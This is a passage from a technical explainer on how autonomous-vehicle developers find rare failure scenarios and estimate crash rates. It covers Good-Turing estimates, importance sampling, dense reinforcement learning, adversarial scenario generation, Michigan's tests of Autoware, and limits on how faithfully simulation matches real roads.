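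At six failures a week, the company would see a new type about once a week. If it fixed all 65 known types perfectly, and the fixes didn't affect the others, about 15% of the original failure rate would remain. After ten weeks, the estimate would also differ between the two fleets in Koopman's argument. It would be close to zero for the fleet with 10 types, because almost no type would have occurred only once, and close to 100% for the fleet with 100,000 types, because nearly all of the 60 or so failures would be the only one of their type.

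The estimate is also subject to chance, and with the counts in the table, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. The method assumes that future failures come from the same mix as past ones, so it is less reliable after a move to a new city or a major software release. It covers only recorded failures and can't indicate how severe the unseen ones will be.

The result also depends heavily on how the company defines its types. If it merged the 30 single failures into ten broader types with three failures each, the estimate would fall from 15% to zero, even though the cars had driven no differently. The crash of 8 May counts as a single event if its type is "forgot a command when the officer was hidden", but perhaps not if its type is "error at an intersection". The 11 closed-lane incidents that Rivers reports from October and November 2026 would count as one type seen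 11 times, or as several types if they had different causes. A company that quotes a Good-Turing figure should publish its definitions, and ideally choose them before it looks at the data.

### The curse of rarity

Once a team has found a rare case, the software still has to learn from it. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng explain why this is hard for deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples. A network has difficulty learning from any event that makes up a tiny share of its data. Liu and Feng therefore consider the shape of the distribution inessential, while Koopman considers the number of types of rare case crucial.

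Training changes a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps. At each step, a computer calculates how each example in a batch would change the parameters and averages the results. This average, called the gradient, is the learning signal.

Suppose that one example in a million is safety-critical and pushes a parameter by 1 in the right direction. Every example also adds a random push of about 1, equally likely in either direction. In a batch of a million examples, the useful pushes add up to 1. The random pushes partly cancel, but their total grows with the square root of the number of examples, so it is typically about 1,000, which hides the useful push.

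Increasing the batch size helps only slowly. The total useful push doesn't match the total random push until the batch contains a trillion examples. If engineers could identify the one critical example and ignore the rest, the useful and random pushes would both be about 1.

Liu and Feng prove a general version, in which variance is the square of the typical random error:

variance using all examples ≥ variance using only critical examples / share of examples that are critical

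For a share of one in a million, the variance is at least a million times larger and the typical error at least a thousand times larger. An event ten times rarer has at least ten times the variance. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential because they measure rarity by the number of zeros, but the term can make the growth sound faster than it is.

The proof assumes that ordinary examples have no effect on the network's parameters on average, and that their random effects are as large as those of critical examples. Liu and Feng say the second assumption is most realistic at the start of training, when the parameters are random. Once a network drives well, ordinary examples should affect its parameters less, so the result probably overstates the problem late in training.

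Established techniques for rebalancing training data can usually handle ratios of up to about 1,000 common examples to 1 rare one, according to Liu and Feng, but the ratio for safety-critical perception often exceeds a million to 1. The imbalance grows as cars become safer, because they produce fewer critical events to learn from.

Identifying the critical examples is also difficult. Liu and Feng point out in their longer preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), that the network needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn what works and what fails. Much of a crash recording may be useless, since nothing critical happens until someone makes a dangerous move. In the crash of 8 May, the important moment for training came when the officer disappeared from view, some time before the impact.

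Liu and Feng propose three approaches, which developers can combine:

- Train with more data on rare events. Engineers can collect such events on the road or generate them in simulation, where they can also make them occur more often than in real traffic. Liu and Feng's own method, dense deep reinforcement learning, discards the uncritical moments when it trains simulated traffic to challenge a car. They report that this greatly reduces the variance, but they also say that there is little theory to guide the use of rare-event data more generally.
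- Build models that generalise and reason better. People learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, mostly without practising emergencies, because they bring general knowledge to the task. Models trained on large amounts of text and images may be able to do something similar, although they sometimes invent things that aren't there.
- Make critical events less frequent. A car can follow conventional rules that keep it away from danger, or use sensors installed along the road to see what its own sensors can't. Liu and Feng warn that the extra information can make decisions worse in critical situations, because it takes time to gather and process.

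The simplest way to handle the hidden officer seems to be a rule that a car stopped by an officer must wait for a new signal. This rule doesn't require a large collection of examples, but someone also has to anticipate that the officer may finish and leave. Without an exception for that case, the car could block the intersection indefinitely.

### Where teams look for rare cases

#### Expert analysis

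Experts can start looking for rare scenarios before a car has driven a mile. The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design can't cope with the situation. Analysts ask what could go wrong with each task the car has to do. For responding to hand signals, they might list an officer the car detects too late, an officer who disappears after signalling, two officers who contradict each other, and a passer-by who waves traffic on without authority.

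An analysis of this kind could have identified the fault behind the crash of 8 May, but it could also produce hundreds of other plausible entries without showing how common each one is or whether the software handles it. Under the standard, developers should reduce the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios as well as known ones, but experts can't tell from a paper analysis how many scenarios they have missed.

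#### Crash databases

Crash databases contain situations that caused harm, often with enough cases to estimate how common they are. But most of the crashes involve human drivers, so speeding, alcohol and tiredness are common causes. Engineers relying on these databases would have little reason to test for mistakes that people are unlikely to make, such as forgetting an officer's signal because a lorry has driven past.

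Reports on driverless cars are more relevant, but they may omit the cause of a crash. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a Waymo report of a collision in Austin in May 2026, probably the crash of 8 May, although the exact date has been removed. According to the report, the Waymo car stopped at an intersection where police were directing traffic, waited for cross traffic to clear and drove on. It then slowed to yield to a car that an officer had directed into the intersection, and the two collided. The Waymo car was travelling at 8 mph, nobody reported an injury, and a tow truck removed both cars.

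The report doesn't mention a signal for the Waymo car to stop, or that the car lost sight of the officer. Companies file this version within five days of a crash, so Waymo may not have known the cause yet. An engineer at another company who designed a test from this description would probably test how a car yields to crossing traffic, and a car with the same fault as Waymo's could pass.

#### Driving logs and near misses

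A fleet's logs cover every mile, including the uneventful ones, so engineers search them with triggers. These are rules that save a recording when, for example, the car brakes hard, the software repeatedly changes its classification of an object, or the car requests remote assistance. Tesla has proposed a "shadow mode", in which the software runs while a person drives and the company looks for moments when the software's choices differ from the driver's. Liu and Feng note that the literature gives no details of how it works. A driverless fleet can't use this method directly because it has no human driving to compare with the software's.

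A sensitive trigger produces a lot of recordings. If it fires once every 100 miles, a fleet driving 6 million miles a week saves 60,000 recordings a week. At a minute each, reviewing them takes 1,000 hours, which is full-time work for 25 people. Engineers can make the trigger stricter, but then it misses some of the cases they want.

Triggers based on sudden movements or hesitation miss mistakes that involve neither. For example, a car that pulls away smoothly against an officer's signal doesn't brake hard or request help. To find that mistake, engineers would need a trigger designed for it, so they would already have to suspect it.

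A search for near misses usually relies on how close two road users came to colliding, in distance or time. Near misses are much more common than crashes, and they can be found without guessing the cause. But in the invented figures for 8 May, 49 of every 50 wrong departures have no hidden vehicle approaching, so most would not count as near misses. The search would also miss an illegal pass of a school bus if the children had already reached the pavement.

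#### Scoring by a model

Companies can also have an AI model watch the recordings. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 20,000 difficult driving clips, taken from logs that Motional, a developer of driverless cars, recorded in cities including Las Vegas and Boston. After Motional's engineers had filtered the logs, the researchers cut them into 30-second clips and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro score each clip's difficulty from 1 to 10 using the front-camera footage. The model also assigned each clip to a predefined type, such as roadworks.

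Clips that scored 5 or more went to human experts, who confirmed 81.72% of them as valid long-tail scenarios. The experts then marked the moment when the car had to make a decision, and each final clip ran from ten seconds before that moment to ten seconds after.

The 81.72% figure means that most of the selected clips were useful, but it doesn't measure how many rare events were among the clips that scored below 5. To estimate that, experts could review a random sample of the low-scoring clips. If they found no rare events in 3,000 of them, the team could use the zero-failure bound to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the low-scoring clips contain one. That could still mean up to about 1,000 missed events in a million clips.

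The selection rule creates a more serious gap because it counted an unusual event only if the car changed its behaviour, for example by braking or changing lane. This usefully excludes strange sights that don't affect driving, but it also excludes cases in which the car should have reacted and didn't, such as driving past a stopped school bus at a constant speed. The front camera may also fail to show a vehicle approaching from the side.

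The clips seem useful for training. Huang and colleagues found that models planned better when their training included explanations of the driving decisions, even if they wrote none while driving. This gives some support to the hope that reasoning can make up for scarce data. However, the same process selected both the training and test clips, so the improvement may not extend to the kinds of events that process missed.

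### Choosing tests and claiming coverage

With more candidates than it can test, a company has to rank them. A reasonable starting point is the expected harm:

expected harm per week = encounters per week × chance of a harmful failure × severity

Suppose a fleet encounters one scenario 1,000 times a week and causes an injury in one of every 100,000 encounters. It encounters another only five times a week, but causes an equally severe injury in one of every 50. The rarer scenario accounts for ten times as many injuries, 0.1 a week compared with 0.01, so it should be tested first. Engineers often run a test to find out the chance of failure, so they have to begin with a guess. A scenario may deserve a test just because they know very little about it.

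Companies can then report how much they have tested as a percentage, called scenario coverage, but the figure depends on what they count. A developer that has tested 950 of the 1,000 scenarios on its list has 95% coverage. If the other 50 include hand-directed traffic and stopped school buses, they could account for much more than 5% of the risk. Coverage of the ODD might mean that the developer has tested rain, darkness and roadworks separately, but not roadworks on a rainy night. Testing a scenario once, at one speed, also covers very little of it, and a test can count towards coverage even if the car fails it.

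A coverage claim is more informative if it accounts for scenarios missing from the test list. For the fleet with 200 logged failures, a list with all 65 known types would cover 100% of the types seen so far but only about 85% of future failures. The 85% would hold only if the cities and software stayed the same and each test reproduced the conditions that caused the failure.

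## Estimating crash rates by simulating rare events more often

A car can pass every test on a list and still crash often, because the list doesn't show how frequently each scenario occurs in traffic. To estimate a crash rate in advance, engineers can simulate ordinary traffic with the variation found on real roads and count the crashes. But a good car hardly ever crashes, so almost all the computing time goes into simulating uneventful driving.

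### Plain random simulation

The simplest method, Monte Carlo simulation, draws each run at random from a model of real traffic:

estimated crash probability = runs that end in a crash / all runs

A count of x crashes typically varies by about √x, so estimating the crash rate with a typical error of 10% requires about 100 crashes. If the car crashes in one of every million encounters, that takes about 100 million simulated encounters.

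At 20 seconds each in real time, the runs would take one computer 63 years, or a thousand computers 23 days. A large company could do that once, but it would have to repeat the work for every software release. A safer car also needs more runs, ten times as many if it crashes a tenth as often.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. Each run has a weight, which is its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the altered traffic. The estimate adds up the weights of the runs that crash:

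estimated crash probability = sum of the weights of the crashes / all runs

Suppose the car crashes only when another driver cuts in sharply. A sharp cut-in happens in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the car crashes in 1% of those, which again gives one crash per million encounters. In the altered traffic, a driver cuts in sharply on every run. Sharp cut-ins are now 10,000 times as common as in reality, so each run has a weight of 0.0001.

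About 100 of the 10,000 runs end in a crash. Their weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 gives an estimated crash rate of one in a million. The typical error is still 10%, because there are again about 100 crashes, but one computer could finish the runs in a little over two days.

In a realistic simulation, the weight is a product with one factor for every decision by every simulated driver. Eight drivers who each make ten decisions a second for 20 seconds make 1,600 decisions. If the altered traffic changed all of them slightly, so that each factor was randomly 10% above or below 1, the product would typically differ from 1 by a factor of about 45. A few runs with enormous weights would then dominate the estimate. Engineers avoid this by altering only the few decisions that matter.

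### When the altered traffic leaves something out

Suppose the crash probability is still one in a million, but only half the crashes follow a sharp cut-in. The other half happen when a driver runs a red light, which also occurs in one of every 10,000 encounters. The car crashes in 0.5% of sharp cut-ins and 0.5% of red-light violations.

If the altered traffic still includes a sharp cut-in on every run but never a red-light violation, 10,000 runs produce about 50 crashes, each with a weight of 0.0001. The estimate is then 0.5 crashes per million encounters, half the true rate. Its 95% interval, about 0.36 to 0.64, looks reasonably precise but excludes the true rate. More runs would only narrow the interval around 0.5.

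The mathematical condition for avoiding this error is that the altered traffic can produce every run that could end in a crash. But meeting it may not help much in practice. Suppose the altered traffic includes red-light violations at their real frequency, once in 10,000 runs, and sharp cut-ins in every other run. A study of 10,000 runs would include about one violation, and the car would almost certainly avoid a crash in that run.

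About 199 of every 200 such studies would therefore still give half the true rate. The other would include a red-light crash with a weight of 1 and give a rate about 100 times too high. The average of all 200 would be correct, which is all "unbiased" means in statistics, but a company that ran only one study would almost certainly get a wrong answer.

Once engineers know about the red-light crashes, they can easily correct the estimate by dividing the runs equally between the two manoeuvres. Each crash then has a weight of 0.0002, and 10,000 runs will give the right rate with a typical error of 14%. Knowing which manoeuvres to include is harder.

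### Training traffic to be dangerous

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to decide when the surrounding traffic should do something dangerous. In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. Their method has six steps:

1. Model ordinary drivers. Using driving data recorded in Michigan, the team estimated how likely a driver is to take each of 33 actions: a lane change to either side, or one of 31 levels of acceleration or braking. Simulated drivers choose an action ten times a second.
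2. Find the critical moments. At each moment, a formula estimates whether a nearby vehicle could cause a crash within about a second. It picks out the most threatening vehicle and a dangerous manoeuvre for it.
3. Give the network one number to choose. This is the probability, from 0.1% to 99.9%, that the chosen vehicle makes the dangerous manoeuvre. Every other vehicle drives normally, which keeps the weights under control.
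4. Score the network on how precise it makes the estimate. A run without a crash scores zero. A crash receives a penalty that grows with its weight. Since a heavily weighted crash is one that the altered traffic produces too rarely, the network learns to produce that kind more often.
5. Discard the uncritical moments before training, which is what makes the learning "dense". In the basic highway simulation, this removed 95.7% of the runs and 99.78% of the individual time steps, so the network learned from about one step in 450.
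6. Collect the training runs from traffic that the network doesn't control. In these runs, the chosen vehicle makes the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time, however the network changes.

The last step prevents the error in the red-light example. If the network learned only from traffic under its own control, any manoeuvre it stopped using would disappear from its training data, along with the crashes that followed. Its score could improve as a result, because it is penalised only for crashes that happen. Feng and colleagues tried this version and found that it underestimated the crash rate.

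#### The speed-up

The team compared how many runs it takes to estimate the crash rate to within 30% in ordinary traffic and in altered traffic. A run is a drive over a fixed distance or route, and its length differs between settings.

| Setting | Runs, ordinary traffic | Runs, altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
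| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the two-lane highway, crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the altered traffic, but the speed-up was only 2,100-fold because the crashes had unequal weights. Some counted for much more than others, so the altered traffic needed about 290 crashes to reach this precision, compared with about 30 in ordinary traffic.

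Feng and colleagues checked the two-lane result against 234 million runs of ordinary simulated traffic, and the crash rates agreed. At the reported rate, those runs contained only about 37 crashes. That is enough to show if a method misses half of all crashes, but a type that makes up 3% of crashes would have appeared about once. The check therefore supports the overall rate much better than the rates for rare types of crash.

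The track tests used a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car was alone on the track. A computer simulated the other vehicles and sent their positions to the car by radio, so the tests didn't cover its ability to detect traffic with its own sensors.

The far larger speed-ups on the tracks aren't comparable with those in the simulations. Even with the altered traffic, a full test would have taken around 10,000 laps, too many for a university team, so the researchers used simpler models of the other drivers. Nobody drove the 25 million ordinary laps either, which would total 100 million km on a 4 km track. The track tests show that the method can run on a real car, but there is no independent crash count to check their estimates against.

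Michigan Engineering gave inconsistent figures for the savings in its publicity article *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing*. It claimed a factor of one thousand in the headline, but in the text it claimed a 99.99% reduction in test miles, which is a factor of ten thousand.

The estimate applies only to the traffic in the model, whatever the speed-up. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the movements of vehicles, but left out factors such as weather and temporary changes to the road. Comparing the results with ordinary simulated traffic can't reveal these gaps, because both simulations leave out the same things. For example, the crash of 8 May 2026 began with a police officer's hand signal. A model without police officers would give that crash a probability of zero, however long the simulation ran.

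### Splitting a rare event into stages

Multilevel splitting estimates the rate of a rare event in stages, without changing how simulated drivers behave. Physicists developed it around 1950 to work out how many particles would get through a thick shield. For driving, engineers can define the stages by how close the car comes to another vehicle, with contact as the last stage.

Suppose there are six stages, and one run in ten gets from each stage to the next. The crash probability is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million. To estimate it, engineers start 5,400 runs and keep the 540 or so that reach the first stage. They copy each one about ten times from that point and let the copies continue with new random decisions. About 540 of the copies reach the second stage, and the engineers repeat the process until some runs end in a crash.

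The estimated crash probability is the product of the shares of runs that got through each stage. In the ideal case, about 32,000 runs give a typical error of 10%, compared with 100 million in plain simulation. The reduction in runs is smaller if many of the final crashes come from the same few early runs, because those crashes aren't independent.

The method works only if the stages measure how close a run is to a crash. On 8 May, the decisive moment was when the car lost the officer's command, but its distance from other vehicles may have looked normal at the time. If so, engineers who measured only distance would have had no reason to copy that run. Engineers also need to save and restart the entire simulation, including the driving software's stored state, which is practical on a computer but not with a real car.

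### Searching for failures

An adversarial search is designed to make the car fail. Feng and colleagues ran one as a side experiment. A network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car and received 20 points for every crash. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, but with dense reinforcement learning the network learned to cause crashes. In one crash, three vehicles boxed the car in.

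A result like this shows that a failure is possible in the simulator, but not how often it would occur, because the score didn't account for how unlikely the manoeuvres were. If a search makes a car crash in half its runs, the 50% depends on how good the search is at finding crashes as well as on the car's weaknesses. To turn it into a crash rate, engineers would need to know the real probability of each run and be sure that the search could find every kind of crash.

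Adaptive stress testing searches simulations for the most likely ways a system could fail. Engineers first used it on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and Koren and colleagues (2018) applied it to driverless cars. A simulated scenario gains points if the car fails and loses points for each unlikely event it includes.

For example, one crash might require a pedestrian to step out late (a probability of 1 in 1,000) and an independent sensor error (1 in 100), for a combined probability of 1 in 100,000. Another might require three independent events of 1 in 1,000 each, for a combined probability of 1 in a billion. The search favors the more likely crash, which is also the one engineers should usually fix first.

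Even the probability of the most likely crash is a poor guide to the total probability of a crash. A search could report a crash path with a probability of 1 in 100 million when the car also has a thousand other crash paths with a probability of 1 in a billion each. Those thousand paths would add up to 1 in a million, 100 times the probability of the reported path.

#### Crashes that a careful driver would have avoided

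Many of the crashes that a search produces are of little use for judging the car, because no driver could have avoided them. For example, another vehicle might swerve into the car from half a metre away.

In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) built CARS, a method that searches for avoidable crashes. It relies on UN Regulation 157, which describes how a "careful and competent" driver would respond to danger. A crash counts against the car only if a computer model of that driver would have avoided it in the same situation.

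At each moment, CARS scores the nearby vehicles and chooses one as the attacker. It switches if another vehicle remains the greater threat for several moments in a row, which happened in 12–16% of runs. A generative model proposes realistic movements for the attacker. The researchers trained this model further in closed-loop simulation, where the tested car's actions change what happens next.

On nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving, the reference driver would have avoided 88.7% of the crashes that CARS produced, about twice the share for the best competing method. The share was similar when the researchers tested two other types of driving software (87.8% and 86.0%). Only 0.04% of the CARS scenarios were physically unrealistic.

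The share of crashes judged avoidable depends on the reference driver. It was 79.7% and 97.1% with two other models, and the crash was avoidable under all three in 73.8% of cases. The share also fell to 76.4% on recorded Chinese highways and 57.5% at German roundabouts. Xiao and colleagues think the roundabout figure is low partly because their reference driver responds by braking, which resolves fewer conflicts on a curve.

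This emphasis on braking also limits which mistakes the method can detect. On 8 May, the main mistake was entering the intersection against an officer's signal. A reference driver that can only brake might have been unable to stop in time once the other vehicle appeared, and the method would then have classed the crash as unavoidable. It is therefore better at detecting slow or weak reactions than decisions to move when the car should have stayed where it was.

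#### Scenarios steered by a language model

Searches usually need numerical targets, such as the smallest gap between two cars, but an engineer may find it easier to ask for "an aggressive cut-in". *Learning from Risk* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to turn descriptions of traffic into numerical targets.

A separate generator, trained first on recorded city and highway traffic, compresses a traffic scene into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into vehicle movements. A small change in the numbers therefore gives a different but plausible scene. The language model takes a description of the scene, identifies possible dangers and assigns weights to a collision, a narrow sideways gap, a sharp turn and a short time to impact. An optimiser then adjusts the scene's numbers to match these weights.

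The language model doesn't generate the vehicles' paths itself. Wang and colleagues say that language models used alone can produce unstable or unrealistic movements in dense traffic. They report that, in the driving simulators CARLA and SMARTS, the combined system covered more high-risk events and gave driving software harder situations than existing methods did.

The system is designed to spread its scenes across low, medium and high risk, so the share that ends in a crash mostly reflects that design choice. The generator represents a scene as a set of vehicles and the relations between them. It can produce new movements for those vehicles, but it cannot represent a police officer's hand signal, even if the language model contains a lot of information about police officers and school buses.

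### An independent test with both methods

An outside tester would want to know a car's specific weaknesses as well as its crash rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-part test that needs no access to the car's software. The first part resembles a driving licence test, and the second uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate.

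In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the same Michigan team tested Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, in a simulation of Mcity, the university's test track. They gave the software the true positions of other road users, so the results measure its decisions without any detection errors.

#### The licence test

The team chose 14 skills, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in. For cut-ins, they collected 11,701 real examples from recorded traffic and calculated how hard a car would have to brake for each combination of gap and speed. They removed the trivial cases and those in which nobody could stop in time, then chose more tests from the hard cases than from the easy ones. The software attempted each case three times and failed the skill if it collided even once.

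Autoware passed six skills: responding to cut-ins, following a vehicle, dealing with a vehicle that drifts into its lane from alongside, stopping for people on a crosswalk, passing a stopped vehicle and obeying a traffic light. It failed the other eight:

| Failed skill | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Responding to a person crossing away from a crosswalk | 79% |
| Responding to an oncoming vehicle that enters its lane | 71% |
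| Responding to a left-turning vehicle | 56% |
| Responding to a vehicle joining a roundabout | 46% |
| Turning right | 32% |
| Joining a roundabout | 7% |
| Responding to a right-turning vehicle | 3% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 3% |

These percentages would be much lower on the road, because the testers chose so many hard cases, but they are useful for comparing the skills and deciding what to fix.

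A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. Autoware completed 108 runs without a collision, three for each of 36 cut-in cases. If the testers had drawn these runs at random, the zero-failure bound would put the collision rate below about 3% at 95% confidence, which is a weak guarantee for a situation as common as a cut-in. Liu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion by assuming that a car that passes one case will probably also pass similar ones.

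#### The crash rate

The simulated drivers sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle, as people do. The team adjusted how often this happened until the mix of crashes resembled the one in Michigan's records. The simulated drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. The close match shows that the adjustment worked, but it is weak evidence that the simulated drivers would behave realistically around a driverless car.

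The test makes the most threatening vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more common. The team chose these manoeuvres with a formula it had published in 2021, before the trained network of Feng and colleagues. The formula predicts crashes by replacing the tested car with a model of a human driver. It should find situations that are difficult for people, but a situation that people handle easily and the software doesn't could stay as rare as it is in ordinary traffic. That would repeat the problem in the red-light example, where most studies miss half the risk. Liu and colleagues allow for some errors in the formula's predictions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

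Over about 3,500 laps and 936 hours, the estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, or one every 332 miles. That is about 1,000 times the human rate of one every 333,000 miles. The figure does not measure the crash rate of commercial services, and the team acknowledges that Autoware may not perform as well as Waymo's system.

A crash rate this high is also easy to measure with plain simulation, which would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. For a car as safe as a human driver, that would take 33 million miles. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the method works for a very safe car. The highway simulation by Feng and colleagues is better evidence, because its car crashed only about 0.6 times per million miles in ordinary traffic.

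Liu and colleagues also describe three faults that appeared during the laps:

- On a small roundabout, Autoware changed its path to avoid a vehicle that was edging in, and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other. The team reported the fault and Autoware's developers fixed it.
- When Autoware had right of way, it didn't react to an aggressive driver until the other vehicle was already in its path. This led to several crashes.
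- While turning left on a green light, it stopped in the intersection for a vehicle that was facing a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic signals. The manual already listed this limitation.

The roundabout fault is the best argument for testing in continuous traffic, because a tester with a fixed list of cases would probably have missed the exact position that triggered it. Because the fault depended on that exact position, it also casts doubt on the licence test's assumption that a car that passes one case will pass similar ones.

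The team also tried the licence test on a real Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system. The Tesla used its own cameras, and low robotic platforms carried a dummy car and a dummy child into its path. It passed all ten cases, five for each of two skills. The trial shows that outsiders can run the test on a commercial car, but it reveals little about the Tesla's safety, because a car with a one-in-four chance of failing each case would still pass ten in a row about once in 18 attempts.

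### Training with near misses

Developers can also use the dangerous traffic to train the car. Henry Liu, who leads the Michigan work, describes a "seesaw problem" in Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026). Engineers find a fault and train the software on simulated variations of it, and then another side of the same fault or a new one appears.

Liu and Feng argued that a network needs near misses as well as crashes, and Liu's team later found that training works better with both. In the team's simulations, near misses were about 1,000 times as common as crashes.

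The university says the approach improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% in tests at Mcity. Its announcement gives no baseline for that figure, which matters because a poor driving system has far more room to improve than a good one. If the 90% means the car crashes a tenth as often, the same improvement would leave Autoware with about 100 times the human crash rate.

A car trained against simulated drivers may learn the habits of those particular drivers, and testing it against the same drivers would then overstate its safety. Developers can reduce this risk by testing against drivers from a different model or from recordings they didn't use in training.

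## How closely simulation matches the road

The Michigan team's estimate of one crash every 332 miles is for Autoware on a simulated copy of a test track. It would apply to a real road only if the simulator resembled that road in everything that affects a crash. Engineers have to check each part of the simulator separately, because each can be wrong on its own.

### The parts of a simulator

A simulator repeats a loop, for example ten times a second. Each time, it computes what the car's sensors would detect, passes this to the driving software, moves the car according to the software's commands, and moves the other road users. At the end, a scoring rule produces a result from the run.

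| Part | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Recordings, maps, or a description by a designer or an AI model | Road layout, signals, weather and everyone's starting position |
| Sensor model | The scene and the positions of the car's sensors | Simulated camera images, laser measurements and radar signals |
| Other road users | Recorded movements, or the current position and speed of everyone nearby | Each person's or vehicle's next movement |
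| Vehicle physics | Steering, brake and accelerator commands, plus the road surface | The tested car's next movement |
| Scoring rule | Everyone's path during the run | A pass, a failure or a number |

#### The scene

A simulated scene contains only what someone recorded while driving or what its designer thought to include. Scenes rebuilt from recordings also have measurable errors. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 4,244 scenes of American roadworks from dashcam video. When they tested the method on recordings with known positions, the median error in the car's path was less than 10 cm, but a whole scene could still be 3 to 9 metres from its true place on the map. A US freeway lane is about 3.7 metres wide, so such a shift could put the car in the wrong lane or off the road.

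To find usable scenes, the team replayed each human driver's own path in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded city driving. All the drivers had got through without incident, so a low score suggested an error in the reconstruction or the map. Only 2,201 scenes (52%) scored above 90 out of 100. The check needs no manual review, but it may remove accurate scenes. A driver who correctly follows cones out of the mapped lanes can lose points, so the remaining scenes may lack some of the most unusual roadworks.

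#### The sensor model

Many research simulators give the software the true position of every road user, as the Michigan team did with Autoware, and test only its decisions. This can hide a fault completely. If a simulator re-created the crash of 8 May 2026 but kept reporting the police officer's position when traffic blocked the view, Waymo's software might never lose the officer's command, and the car would then pass the test.

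When a simulator produces camera images, researchers often compare them with real ones pixel by pixel. Ghosh and colleagues tested OmniRe, a program that reconstructs driving scenes, by having it generate views missing from its input. Its best result was a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.4 decibels, which means a typical pixel was wrong by about 8% of the full brightness range.

An engineer also needs to know whether the driving software reacts to the simulated and real images in the same way. Suppose it detects a traffic cone from 80 metres in simulation but from only 60 metres on the road. At 40 mph, the simulated car has an extra second to react, and the engineer can't tell this from the pixel error.

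#### Other road users

In log replay, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. In closed-loop simulation, they respond to it. (Some researchers call both versions closed-loop, because the tested car can leave its recorded path in either.)

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres a second (34 mph), with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. In the recording, neither car brakes. New software in the front car notices a pedestrian near the kerb and brakes to a stop, losing 4 metres a second of speed every second. The outcome depends on the car behind:

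| What the car behind does | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Log replay: keeps its recorded speed | Hits the front car after 3.2 seconds, going 28 mph faster |
| Closed loop: brakes equally hard after 1 second | Stops 5 metres behind |
| Closed loop: brakes equally hard after 2 seconds | Hits the front car after 3.5 seconds, going 18 mph faster |

Log replay produces a crash that an attentive driver would have avoided, because the recorded car behind cannot react. In the closed-loop version, the assumption about human attention determines the crash rate. The driver behind has 1.33 seconds to react, the time it takes to cover the 20-metre gap. If 5% of the simulated drivers take longer, 5% of the runs end in a crash, and if 10% do, the crash rate doubles.

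Log replay can also hide a fault. If a recorded driver slowed down to let the original car turn, that driver slows down in every replay, even when the software being tested turns without checking for a gap.

Ghosh and colleagues tested five planners, programs that choose a car's path, with both kinds of traffic on their 2,201 scenes. For the reactive traffic, they used a standard formula called the intelligent driver model:

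acceleration = maximum × [1 − (speed / desired speed)⁴ − (desired gap / actual gap)²]

The planner with the best score collided in 4.7% of scenes with recorded traffic and in 1.6% with reactive traffic, where a formula controls the other drivers. For the planner that collided most, the share fell from 51.8% to 39.1%. Neither version gives a real collision rate, because recorded drivers never adapt, while the formula's drivers react instantly and are never distracted.

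*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) says that in simplified traffic simulations, other road users can be made to always yield. A planner may then accelerate when it should give way and still avoid a simulated collision.

#### Vehicle physics

The physics model determines, among other things, how far the car travels after it starts to brake:

braking distance = speed² / (2 × friction × gravity)

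The braking distance from 40 mph is about 20 metres with a friction coefficient of 0.8, typical of dry asphalt, and 41 metres with a coefficient of 0.4, realistic for a wet road. A simulator that uses the wrong coefficient could show a car stopping comfortably when a real one would crash. Engineers can remove this error by driving a real car on a track among simulated vehicles, as Feng and colleagues did, but then they can test only the surfaces that the track has.

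#### The scoring rule

On the nuPlan benchmark, human drivers' recorded driving scores only 85 out of 100 in one set of difficult scenes, so a planner that scores 90 on those scenes may not have driven better than a person.

A planner's score in simulated roadworks depends on which lanes the scoring rule counts as drivable. Ghosh and colleagues first counted only the lanes on the human driver's route, and then all mapped lanes. The best planner's score rose from 57.5 to 68.8, because the looser rule no longer penalised it for entering lanes that the roadworks had closed. However, the stricter rule can penalise a safe route that the human driver didn't choose.

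Sun and colleagues tested two published planners, Poutine and RAP, in 151 difficult scenes from a Waymo dataset. Annotators compared each planned path with the human driver's and judged that Poutine's path added a danger in 65% of scenes and RAP's in 51%. Yet Poutine's paths were closer to the human ones on average (2.44 metres away, compared with 2.62 for RAP's). Even in the group of paths with the highest scores from the dataset's human raters, 40% added a danger.

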